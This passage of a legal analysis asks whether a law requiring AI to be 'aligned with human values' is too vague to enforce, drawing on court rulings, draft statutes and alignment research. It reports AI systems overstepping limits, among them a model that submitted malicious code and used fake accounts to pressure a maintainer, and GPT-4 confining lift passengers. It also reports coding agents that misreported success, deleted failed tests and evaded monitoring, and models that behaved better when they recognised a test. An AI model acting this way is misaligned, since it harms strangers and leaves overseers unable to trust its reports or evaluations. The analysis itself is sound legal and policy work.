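Zalando also claimed that the counting rules were too imprecise to satisfy legal certainty. One complaint concerned the German text, which seemed to cover only users with their "Sitz", or domicile, in the EU. According to the European Court of Justice's summary, the court answered that the other language versions made it clear that users are counted by where they are when they use the site. Zalando had itself counted them that way. Judge Bernal answered xAI similarly when he noted how easily the company used the word "dataset".

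The other complaint was about the counting method, because the Act doesn't say how to treat visitors who refuse cookies or visits by automated programs. Zalando has complained on its website that some platforms reported all visitors while others reported only logged-in customers. The court replied that a platform must choose a reliable method, which may overcount people but not undercount them. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the judges held that this flexibility didn't make the rule uncertain, even though the Commission had never used its power to adopt detailed counting rules and another EU law contained some.

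Garot (2026), in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, attributes the open wording to the variety of services it has to cover. The court noted that the shortest visit that counts could range from three to 45 seconds, depending on the service. It wasn't troubled by overcounting, because the law sets a threshold and a platform's exact total doesn't matter. That holds for a site with 83 million users, but one with 44 million might object, because a generous count could push it over the threshold and subject it to all the extra duties.

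The ruling gives defenders of Article 55 some support because it confirms that an EU law can leave professionals to choose a method. In *Zalando*, however, the method was for finding a number that exists, and the legislature had fixed the threshold. A developer deciding how far to reduce the risk of a biological attack has to both estimate the risk and work out the limit. The judges also accepted, in answering Zalando's separate argument about equal treatment, that marketplaces can create systemic risks by spreading dangerous or illegal products. This was an easy example because Zalando hadn't disputed that such sales were possible.

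### Later rulings

A week after *Zalando*, the same court ruled for Meta and TikTok in a dispute about the annual fee that very large platforms pay for their supervision. The fee depends partly on user numbers, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the decisions that fixed each company's fee. As Garot explains, the court annulled those decisions because the method belonged in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The court left the fees in place for the time being and gave the Commission a year to adopt a delegated act.

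The Meta and TikTok rulings limit how the Commission can fill a gap in a law, although the companies didn't win because the law was vague. The rulings resemble the German beef labelling case, in which the rule was clear enough but the wrong body had written it. They are also somewhat hard to reconcile with *Zalando*, because detailed counting rules were optional for deciding which platforms have extra duties but compulsory for charging those platforms. The Commission has appealed against both rulings.

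The General Court ruled on 14 October 2026 in a case brought by Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat. Legal certainty was again an issue, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), and Peers reports that the court rejected the challenge. Companies have therefore not yet overturned a designation under the Digital Services Act by arguing that its rules are unclear. Zalando's appeal to the Court of Justice is pending, and MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists damage to legal certainty among the appeal's six grounds.

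These cases all concerned designations and fees, not punishments. In February 2026, X, Elon Musk's social media company, challenged a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), a press release from ADF International, which supports X, describes this as the first such challenge. The fine concerns transparency duties, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, so a judgment might reveal more about process duties than about systemic risk.

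No EU court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether a duty in the AI Act is clear enough. Cases have had little time to arise, since most fines under the Act became possible only in August 2026 or later. A developer might get a ruling without waiting for a fine if the Commission formally designated its model as posing a systemic risk. It could then do as Zalando did and ask the General Court to annul the decision, arguing that the rules behind it are too vague. Otherwise it would probably have to wait for a fine or persuade a national court to refer the question, as the shipping organisations did in *Intertanko*.

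## Does "aligned" have a meaning that experts share and a regulator can test?

In *Connally*, the Supreme Court accepted that a broadly worded law can be valid if the people it governs know the special meaning of its terms well enough to apply them. A government defending the sample clause could argue that "aligned" is an engineering term, and that only companies with many engineers have to understand it. This argument depends on engineers agreeing on what the word means.

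### Five meanings and one request

Researchers and officials use "aligned" for at least five different aims. Kolt and colleagues report that the main approaches in systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have focused on following users' instructions, advancing developers' interests and avoiding harmful behaviour. Alignment can also mean serving the interests of society as a whole, which they think most current techniques neglect. They propose aligning AI systems with the law.

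The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given" (AISI, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also trained them on values. One of its principles favours responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" (quoted in He, Nadeem and colleagues, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

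These meanings can require different behaviour from the same system. Suppose a woman gives an AI agent the password to her elderly father's bank account and tells it to stop every regular payment except rent and food. She has forgotten about the electricity bill. She does want to cancel his chess club membership, although the club is the only place he sees his friends. She has no legal authority over the account.

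| Aligned with | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | Stops all the other payments, including electricity |
| The user's intentions | Keeps paying for electricity, but cancels the chess club |
| The father's interests | Keeps paying for both |
| Human values | Asks the father first, if his independence matters most, or obeys the daughter, if family duty does |
| The law | Stops nothing |

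No developer can build a system that does all of these. The sample clause also uses the only meaning in the table that doesn't give a single answer. A court could try to make the clause enforceable by adopting AISI's definition, but "acts as intended" is hard to reconcile with the words "human values", since people often intend things that others consider wrong.

A shared meaning could still develop, as it did for "reasonable". Standards bodies often speed this up by writing a definition that a whole industry accepts. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described a plan to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". That suggests a government lawyer would have had trouble finding an agreed standard for aligned systems to cite in December 2026.

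### How often interpreters disagree

Developers write down the principles they want their systems to follow, and a legislature could likewise replace "human values" with a list. To test how consistently such principles can be applied, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude and turned each into a duty. For example, an instruction to choose the response that "most supports" freedom became a rule that the response must support freedom.

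They then sampled real conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and chatbots. Five AI models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule. The comparison of all 56 rules used 1,000 conversations.

He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is:

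H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of judges who gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. If all five judges agree, H is zero. On a yes-or-no question, with base-2 logarithms, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85%. One required the response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. The other, one of the closest on the list to "aligned with human values", required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

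The 85% disagreement rate is striking because five judges flipping coins would disagree about 94% of the time. The rate of one half is less alarming than it sounds, because a single dissenter breaks a consensus. If each judge independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, the panel would fail to agree in about half of the conversations.

Some of the disagreement probably came from the experiment itself. The judges were AI models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so they may have made mistakes. Anthropic also wrote its principles for comparing two responses, which is easier than deciding whether one response is good enough. And many ordinary conversations have little to do with the rule. If a chatbot corrects a spreadsheet formula, one judge might say the answer shows no desire to benefit humanity, while another might say nothing in it conflicts with such a desire.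 But the sample clause would create the same difficulty, because it covers everything an AI system does.

The judges also differed in how broadly they read the rules. He et al. selected the conversations where narrow and broad readings led to opposite results, and checked which reading each judge had followed without guidance. All five favoured broad readings overall, though to different degrees, and for a few rules most preferred narrow ones.

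A broad reading of a rule can have odd results. In another example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 played the operator of a lift, bound by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not let humans come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety.

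Guidance on interpretation helped. He and colleagues told the judges to interpret the five most disputed rules using one of 12 strategies adapted from those lawyers use for statutes, such as keeping to the literal text or following the rule's purpose. For all five rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy. Rewriting unclear rules also made judgments more consistent. But only a few of the strategies improved agreement on "humanity's benefit", while many improved it on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. A legislature that kept a phrase like "human values" could therefore expect less help from an interpretive guide.

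The experiment bears on fair notice because the Supreme Court treats disagreement over how a law applies as a sign of vagueness, as in *Connally* and *Johnson*. A developer could commission a similar experiment on the sample clause, with lawyers and engineers as judges, and show the results to a court. The government could point to the other 36 rules, on which the original judges agreed in at least half of the conversations. So a rule about values won't necessarily divide its readers, but the broadest ones are a poor choice for a law that punishes people.

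### Could existing law supply the meaning?

Aligning AI with existing law would avoid much of this argument, because legislatures and courts have already settled many disputes about how people should behave. Kolt and colleagues propose that an AI system shouldn't commit fraud when marketing a product or infringe copyright when building a website, whether or not those laws apply to machines. They favour law largely because it has public legitimacy, since in a democracy accountable institutions make it in the open.

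One objection is that law is itself ambiguous, including about which jurisdiction's law applies. A user in Warsaw might ask a system made in California and running on Dutch servers to arrange an assisted death in the Netherlands, where the law on assisted dying is much more permissive than in Poland. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose which law applies.

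Knowing which country's law applies doesn't always settle the matter either. If the daughter in the earlier example had a document that let her manage her father's money "for his benefit", lawyers could still argue about whether it allowed her to cancel the chess club. As He and colleagues point out, legislators sometimes choose ambiguous wording because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers.

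But legal systems have ways to reduce ambiguity that AI developers mostly lack. Agencies write detailed rules under broad statutes, higher courts correct lower ones, and earlier decisions bind later judges. He and colleagues found no comparable safeguards in the methods companies use to train systems on written principles. A developer that doesn't know whether an act counts as fraud can ask a lawyer to look up how courts have decided similar cases, but a lawyer can't do that for "human values".

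A bigger problem is that a duty to make AI systems obey every law would cover thousands of minor rules, so a regulator could probably find some breach by almost any widely used system. Judge Wu had much the same objection to prosecuting people for any breach of MySpace's terms. Limiting the duty to a short list of serious crimes, like the one in California's SB 53, would reduce that risk.

The law also permits much behaviour that people would call misaligned. For example, it is not a crime for a chatbot to flatter a lonely user into talking to it all night. Kolt and colleagues accept this limit of legal alignment and want other approaches to complement it.

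### Failures that almost everyone recognises

The word "aligned" has more meaning than the disagreements over it can suggest. Experts who disagree about the chess club can still agree that some systems have gone badly wrong, and an incident in July 2026 is a good example.

AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure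 its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

This was a failure under practically every meaning of alignment. The model exceeded its instructions, did something AISI hadn't intended, threatened the interests of strangers, and behaved in a way few people would defend. A human who did the same would probably have broken the law. Anthropic and AISI investigated separately, and both treated the incident as an alignment issue.

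The same is true of a system that deceives its users about its work, or one that copies itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown. There are exceptions. A user may want an opponent that bluffs at poker, and a hospital's system should ignore a shutdown order from a hacker. But courts routinely deal with exceptions of this kind.

A government could use this agreement to defend the sample clause. In Europe, it could cite *Cantoni* and argue that the clause is clear in most cases. A developer whose system had attacked a stranger's software project could hardly argue that the clause was unclear as applied to it. But in the United States, a few obvious violations wouldn't be enough to save the clause under *Johnson*. The agreement is also about particular acts, which a legislature could name without using the word "aligned".

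People can disagree about the cause of even an obvious failure. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. A developer could argue that its system was mistaken rather than misaligned, just as a soldier who fires live rounds believing they are blanks isn't a murderer. That defence is weaker here because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

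### Could a test replace the definition?

A legislature could try to avoid defining alignment by naming a test that every system must pass. Drink-driving laws work this way. A driver with too much alcohol in his blood breaks the law even if he drives perfectly, and everyone knows what the police will measure. Unlike a driver's blood alcohol level, though, an AI system's behavior may change if the system notices that it is being tested.

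Developers' own assessments don't offer a ready-made pass mark. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusions with a series of graded claims. For instance, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all their behaviour, and only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if they did. Among the limitations it lists, models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

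In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems as "low rather than very low". The company said it was less certain because of recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The risk rating remained "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. But he described Anthropic's risk ratings in general as "a function of vibes", meaning the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good.

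A rating like this may be a sensible basis for releasing a model, but a court couldn't treat it as proof of compliance with the sample clause. The rating concerns catastrophes, so a model could receive a low rating and still mislead its users about small things. What counts as "low" is also a judgment, made by a company that wants to sell the model.

### When a system suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats it as a key problem for alignment evaluations because models may change their behaviour when they recognise a test. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic conditions of use to give models fewer clues that they are being tested.

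AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one alignment test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Either the clues that a model is being tested are still easy to find, or the models are very suspicious.

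The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model misbehaves 96% of the time when nobody is testing it. A careful employee might wonder whether a customer is a secret inspector and still give everyone the same service. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. They found signs of such influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

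A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the figures come from a single task. If the result holds up, a regulator that announced its tests would see much less cheating than customers do.

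Experts also disagree about how to explain good results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. If experts from the two organizations testified on opposite sides of a case about the sample clause, the judge would face much the same problem Judge Tjoflat imagined in *LabMD*, where two qualified experts disagree and the text doesn't help the judge choose between them.

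### What a pass would prove in court

A regulator therefore may not be able to tell from a passed test how the system behaves in use. Volkswagen exploited a similar gap by programming diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. The cars passed, then polluted far more on the road. US authorities could still prove a violation because the law limited pollution and also banned devices that defeat emissions controls. But an AI system can learn to recognise tests even if its developer never intended it to.

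A statute that defined "aligned" as passing a named test would be clear, but a developer whose system passed would have complied even if the system later emptied strangers' bank accounts. If the statute left the term undefined, passing a test would be only one piece of evidence, and a developer could pass every test it knew of and still be fined for what its system did later.

Under *Fox*, a law isn't vague just because a violation is hard to prove, so evaluation awareness alone wouldn't give a developer a good vagueness argument. But the sample clause doesn't specify which fact a test should prove. One regulator could test whether a system follows instructions and another whether it refuses immoral ones, and each could fail a system that the other would pass. Enforcement could therefore be arbitrary, and more realistic tests wouldn't fix that.

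A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass, because a system that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. In a criminal trial, the defence could still argue that the model's belief leaves a reasonable doubt about how it treats real people.

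Test results would be more useful under a duty of care, because the court would be judging the developer's diligence. A developer that ran good tests and acted on the results would have a strong defence even if the tests missed something. Its defence would be weaker if it relied on a passing result despite its own data showing that the model behaved better when it detected signs of a test.

### Measuring behaviour in use

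Regulators could also examine what systems do after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and requiring developers to renew their authorisation.

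*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this kind of measurement is possible. Zhang and her colleagues at the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. They found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success and of agents evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

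These sessions weren't tests, so the results are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than a laboratory score would be. They also concern specific acts that a regulator could find in a log. But the sample clause doesn't specify how a regulator should treat a rate of 2%. A court could decide that "ensure" allows for occasional failures, but it would then have to invent an acceptable rate.

Read literally, a legal duty to make AI "aligned" allows no unintended behavior. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. On that reading, every developer of a widely used AI agent would probably already be breaking the law, and the regulator could choose which to punish.

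## Would the duty survive, and which rewording would help?

No court has ruled on a duty to make AI "aligned with human values", so we can only use rulings on other laws to predict how courts would treat the sample clause. Those rulings suggest that US courts would refuse to enforce it as a criminal law, and probably as a civil duty too. The EU's Court of Justice would probably keep it as a civil duty by giving it a narrower meaning. National courts in Europe would disagree about whether anyone could go to prison for breaking it.

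### Three cases

Suppose one developer's chatbot causes three complaints in a year. It gives a user expert help in making a nerve agent, and he kills 60 people. It tells a man that his plan to open a fourth restaurant is brilliant, although his accounts show that the other three lose money. He loses his house. It refuses to tell a terminally ill woman how to apply for an assisted death, which is legal where she lives.

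Nearly everyone would agree that helping with the killing goes against human values. The flattery is harder to judge because praise is a matter of degree, and the man may have wanted encouragement. People's disagreement about the refusal is one of principle, so more facts about the conversation wouldn't settle it.

| Penalty | Mass killing | Flattery | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine in the US | Stands only if the clause survives a facial challenge | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |
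| Prison in the US | Probably fails, because the whole clause is void | Fails | Fails |
| Fine under EU law | Probably stands if the developer was careless | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| Prison under a European country's law | Depends on the country | Fails | Fails |

### A civil fine in the United States

A state defending the clause would rely on *Hoffman Estates*, since the clause regulates businesses and carries only a civil fine. The state would also argue that a developer whose system helped to kill 60 people can't complain that the law is unclear to others. If the judges applied that rule literally, the clause would survive.

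A few obvious violations probably wouldn't save the clause. Under *Johnson*, they can't save a law that has no standard for other cases. The clause also covers a great deal of speech, which calls for clearer wording, and the Ninth Circuit has found "well-being" too vague in a civil law on businesses. "Human values" is broader than "well-being" and has none of the aids the Supreme Court listed in *Connally*, such as a settled technical meaning or a long line of decisions. A court in California would therefore probably block the clause before anyone enforced it. Courts elsewhere are harder to predict because *Wyndham* required so little clarity in civil laws.

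If the clause survived, the developer could still challenge each fine. It would have a strong case against the fine for the refusal, because the regulator would be punishing one side of a moral debate. It could challenge the fine for the flattery by asking how much praise the law allows, and the regulator would have to make up an answer.

### Prison in the United States

The clause has no knowledge requirement, so an engineer could go to prison for a result she had tried to prevent. It also gives prosecutors no guidance on whom to charge, which was the main defect of the statute in *Kolender*.

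A federal court could try to save an Act of Congress by narrowing it, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling*. But the justices in that case had decades of earlier prosecutions to draw on, and nobody has prosecuted a developer for misalignment. The court would most likely declare the clause void, even if the first defendant had released the system that helped the killer. Prosecutors could still charge that defendant with another crime, such as manslaughter, if they could prove recklessness.

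### Fines and prison in Europe

The Court of Justice would have more legal text to draw on than an American court. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the values on which the EU is founded, including human dignity, freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and the Charter sets out rights in more detail. The Court could hold that "human values" means these values and rights. Helping with a mass killing would violate the right to life on any reading, and a developer that had never tested its system for such help could hardly claim surprise.

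The Charter protects life, dignity, private life and the freedom to receive information, but it doesn't rank them, so it wouldn't settle whether the refusal breached the duty. A court would probably cancel a fine for the refusal but leave the clause in force.

The EU can't imprison anyone, but it can adopt directives that require member states to create certain crimes. A directive containing the sample clause might survive, as the one on ship pollution did, because each parliament would still have to define the offence. A parliament that copied the clause word for word would only move the vagueness into national law. German and French courts would probably strike the clause down. Dutch courts might uphold a conviction over the nerve agent, since they expect professionals to know when they are taking an obvious risk. The Strasbourg court could accept that conviction under *Cantoni*.

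### The best argument for the clause

A good government lawyer would admit that people disagree about human values and ask the court to limit the clause to cases where they agree. On this reading, a developer breaks the law only if its system causes serious harm that is inconsistent with every plausible meaning of "aligned". The nerve agent and the July 2026 attack on a stranger's software project would count, but the flattery and the refusal would not. Developers could accept this, since they already train their systems to avoid such harm and advertise that they do. Judges are also supposed to prefer a reading that keeps a law valid.

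This argument gives the clause a real chance of surviving as a civil duty. Its weakness is that judges would have to add the word "serious", a requirement of general agreement and probably some element of fault. Federal judges can't make such additions to a state law, and a legislature that wanted the narrow duty could write it in a few lines.

Other legislatures have already reacted this way. Vermont, South Carolina and Nebraska have passed laws similar to California's but with tighter language, according to the lawyer Ariel Fox Johnson (2026) in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. She advises legislatures to define terms like "best interests of children" or leave them out, although she had filed a brief supporting the California law that used them. The sample clause could be tightened in at least five ways. The drafts that follow are all invented,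 though most borrow from real texts.

### A list of forbidden behaviours

> A developer shall not release an AI system that (a) gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) breaks into a computer or account without its owner's permission; or (c) evades its developer's control.

These items come from the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, and the list would need the same exception so that a system could still explain what is in a chemistry textbook.

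The wording would probably be clear enough to support a fine in the US or the EU. "Expert-level" is a matter of degree, but juries can compare a system's answer with what a trained chemist would have said. Making violations of the list a crime would be riskier, because a developer would be liable for every failure, however rare. A system that answers a billion questions might give dangerous help once, after a user spent weeks tricking it. If nearly every large developer eventually breaks the law, prosecutors can choose whom to charge, which troubled Judge Wu in *Drew*. Clear wording doesn't prevent that, so the list needs to either tolerate some rate of failure or require fault.

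### A knowledge requirement

> A developer shall not release an AI system that it knows is not aligned with human values.

This version barely helps, for the reason that the Ninth Circuit gave about "reason to know" in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

A knowledge requirement helps much more when it concerns a fact. A criminal law against releasing a system that the developer "knows gives expert-level help in making a chemical weapon" would probably survive a vagueness challenge in the US and most of Europe. It would also protect an engineer who tested her system carefully but missed something.

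The drawback is that a developer could avoid liability by not testing. US courts limit this tactic in other fields by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that this applies only if the defendant believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A legislature could write that rule into the clause, but it wouldn't cover a developer that failed to test out of laziness.

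### Reasonable care against a defined catastrophe

> A large developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its AI system from materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The numbers again come from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for but doesn't impose a duty of care against those risks. The bill that the New York State Assembly first considered in 2025 came closer to such a duty. It would have banned deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. A first violation could have cost up to 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and later ones up to 15%.

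That ban did not reach the final law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The idea reappeared in Illinois in Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill that would have barred large developers from using or deploying a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

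Hochul's concern about specificity doesn't mean that a court would have struck the ban down. People can count deaths, and judges have long experience with "reasonable". In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the usual comparison as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and might prevent a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. It is worth buying if it removes a risk greater than 1 in 50,000. One expert might put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between them, since such a pandemic has never happened.

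Under *Fox*, this is mostly a problem of proof, not vagueness. A civil version of the duty would probably survive in the US under *Wyndham*. If violations could lead to prison, the legislature should replace "reasonable care" with a ban on recklessness. European courts would probably accept even "serious negligence", as the Court of Justice did in *Intertanko*.

### A published plan that the developer must follow

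> A large developer shall publish and follow a document describing how its AI system is meant to behave and how the developer tests and corrects it, in enough detail for an outsider to check.

Three states have passed laws of this kind, though the plans they require cover catastrophic risks, not behaviour in general. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds and use outside evaluators. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but requires a description "in detail".

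The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois followed in July with a law that adds yearly audits by an independent firm. The auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

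The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), a bill drafted for Congress by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, comes closer to addressing alignment. It would require developers to publish a "Model Behavior Specification" if they have at least 25 million monthly US users and minors might foreseeably use their products. The document would have to describe the system's goals and "alignment", its tone, its handling of sensitive topics, the rules no user can override, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

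| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Must the developer follow its document? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Yes, with a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
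| Ball's draft | A private draft, not law | Not expressly | No amount given; the FTC could seek civil penalties |

Ball's specification is the only model here that deals with all three complaints. A developer would have to disclose its rule on weapons and its policies on praise and assisted dying, and the state wouldn't have to decide which policies are right. The draft doesn't expressly require a developer to follow its specification, but it treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC could probably argue that a developer deceives the public if it publishes one policy and trains its system on another. The part on sensitive topics may be vulnerable because it resembles the California law on social media companies' content policies that the Ninth Circuit blocked on free speech grounds.

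A duty to follow one's own plan gives the developer good notice, because the developer chose the words. But the plan can be vague, as the first public dispute under SB 53 showed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for models with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

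OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested this one couldn't. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

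If a developer's plan is unclear, a court would have to decide whether to interpret it in favour of the developer or the state. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and applying that rule to the plan would favour the state. But they are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule that could reasonably mean something else. If courts declined to penalise developers for this reason, developers would have a reason to write vague plans.

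Legislators have already drafted ways to prevent this. New York's first bill required plans to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, but the final law has no such sentence. Didech's bill would have made auditors report any part of a plan that was too unclear to check. To be enforceable, this redraft needs at least one of these requirements.

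Clear plans can still be weak. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards.

The plan duty would probably survive as a civil law in the US and the EU. A prison sentence for breaking it would be much harder to defend. A German court refused to let a ministry decide which beef-labelling violations were crimes, so it is very unlikely to let a private company make that kind of decision.

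### A general duty with binding agency rules

> A developer shall keep its AI system under effective human control, as specified in rules that the agency adopts to prevent death, serious injury and major property damage. The agency may penalise a developer only for breaking a rule already in force.

This draft solves most of the notice problem, because a developer can read the rules and ignore the general phrase. The agency could require a tested shutdown procedure or ban systems from using passwords that their users didn't supply. RAISE takes a small step in this direction by letting a new office in New York's financial regulator adopt rules to implement the law.

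The difficulty is how much a legislature may leave to an agency. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to a programme in which telecommunications companies pay to extend services to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had let the FCC decide how much to collect. The Court upheld the programme by six votes to three because Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. For example, the law required the FCC to consider whether a service was essential to education, public health or public safety, and whether most households already had it.

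The redraft would probably pass, since it identifies the harms the rules must prevent. A law telling an agency to define "aligned with human values" would be more likely to fail. The Court has accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", but it reads them in light of the law's particular subject, such as broadcasting. Nothing in "human values" would stop the agency from regulating what a chatbot tells people about religion. Justice Gorsuch dissented in *Consumers' Research*, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, and would demand more from Congress. The Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance.

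The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for delegating too much power in only one year, 1935. One of those laws let trade groups draft "codes of fair competition" that became binding, with criminal penalties, once the president approved them. If Congress plans to turn the AI industry's own best practices into law, it should have an agency independently review and adopt them.

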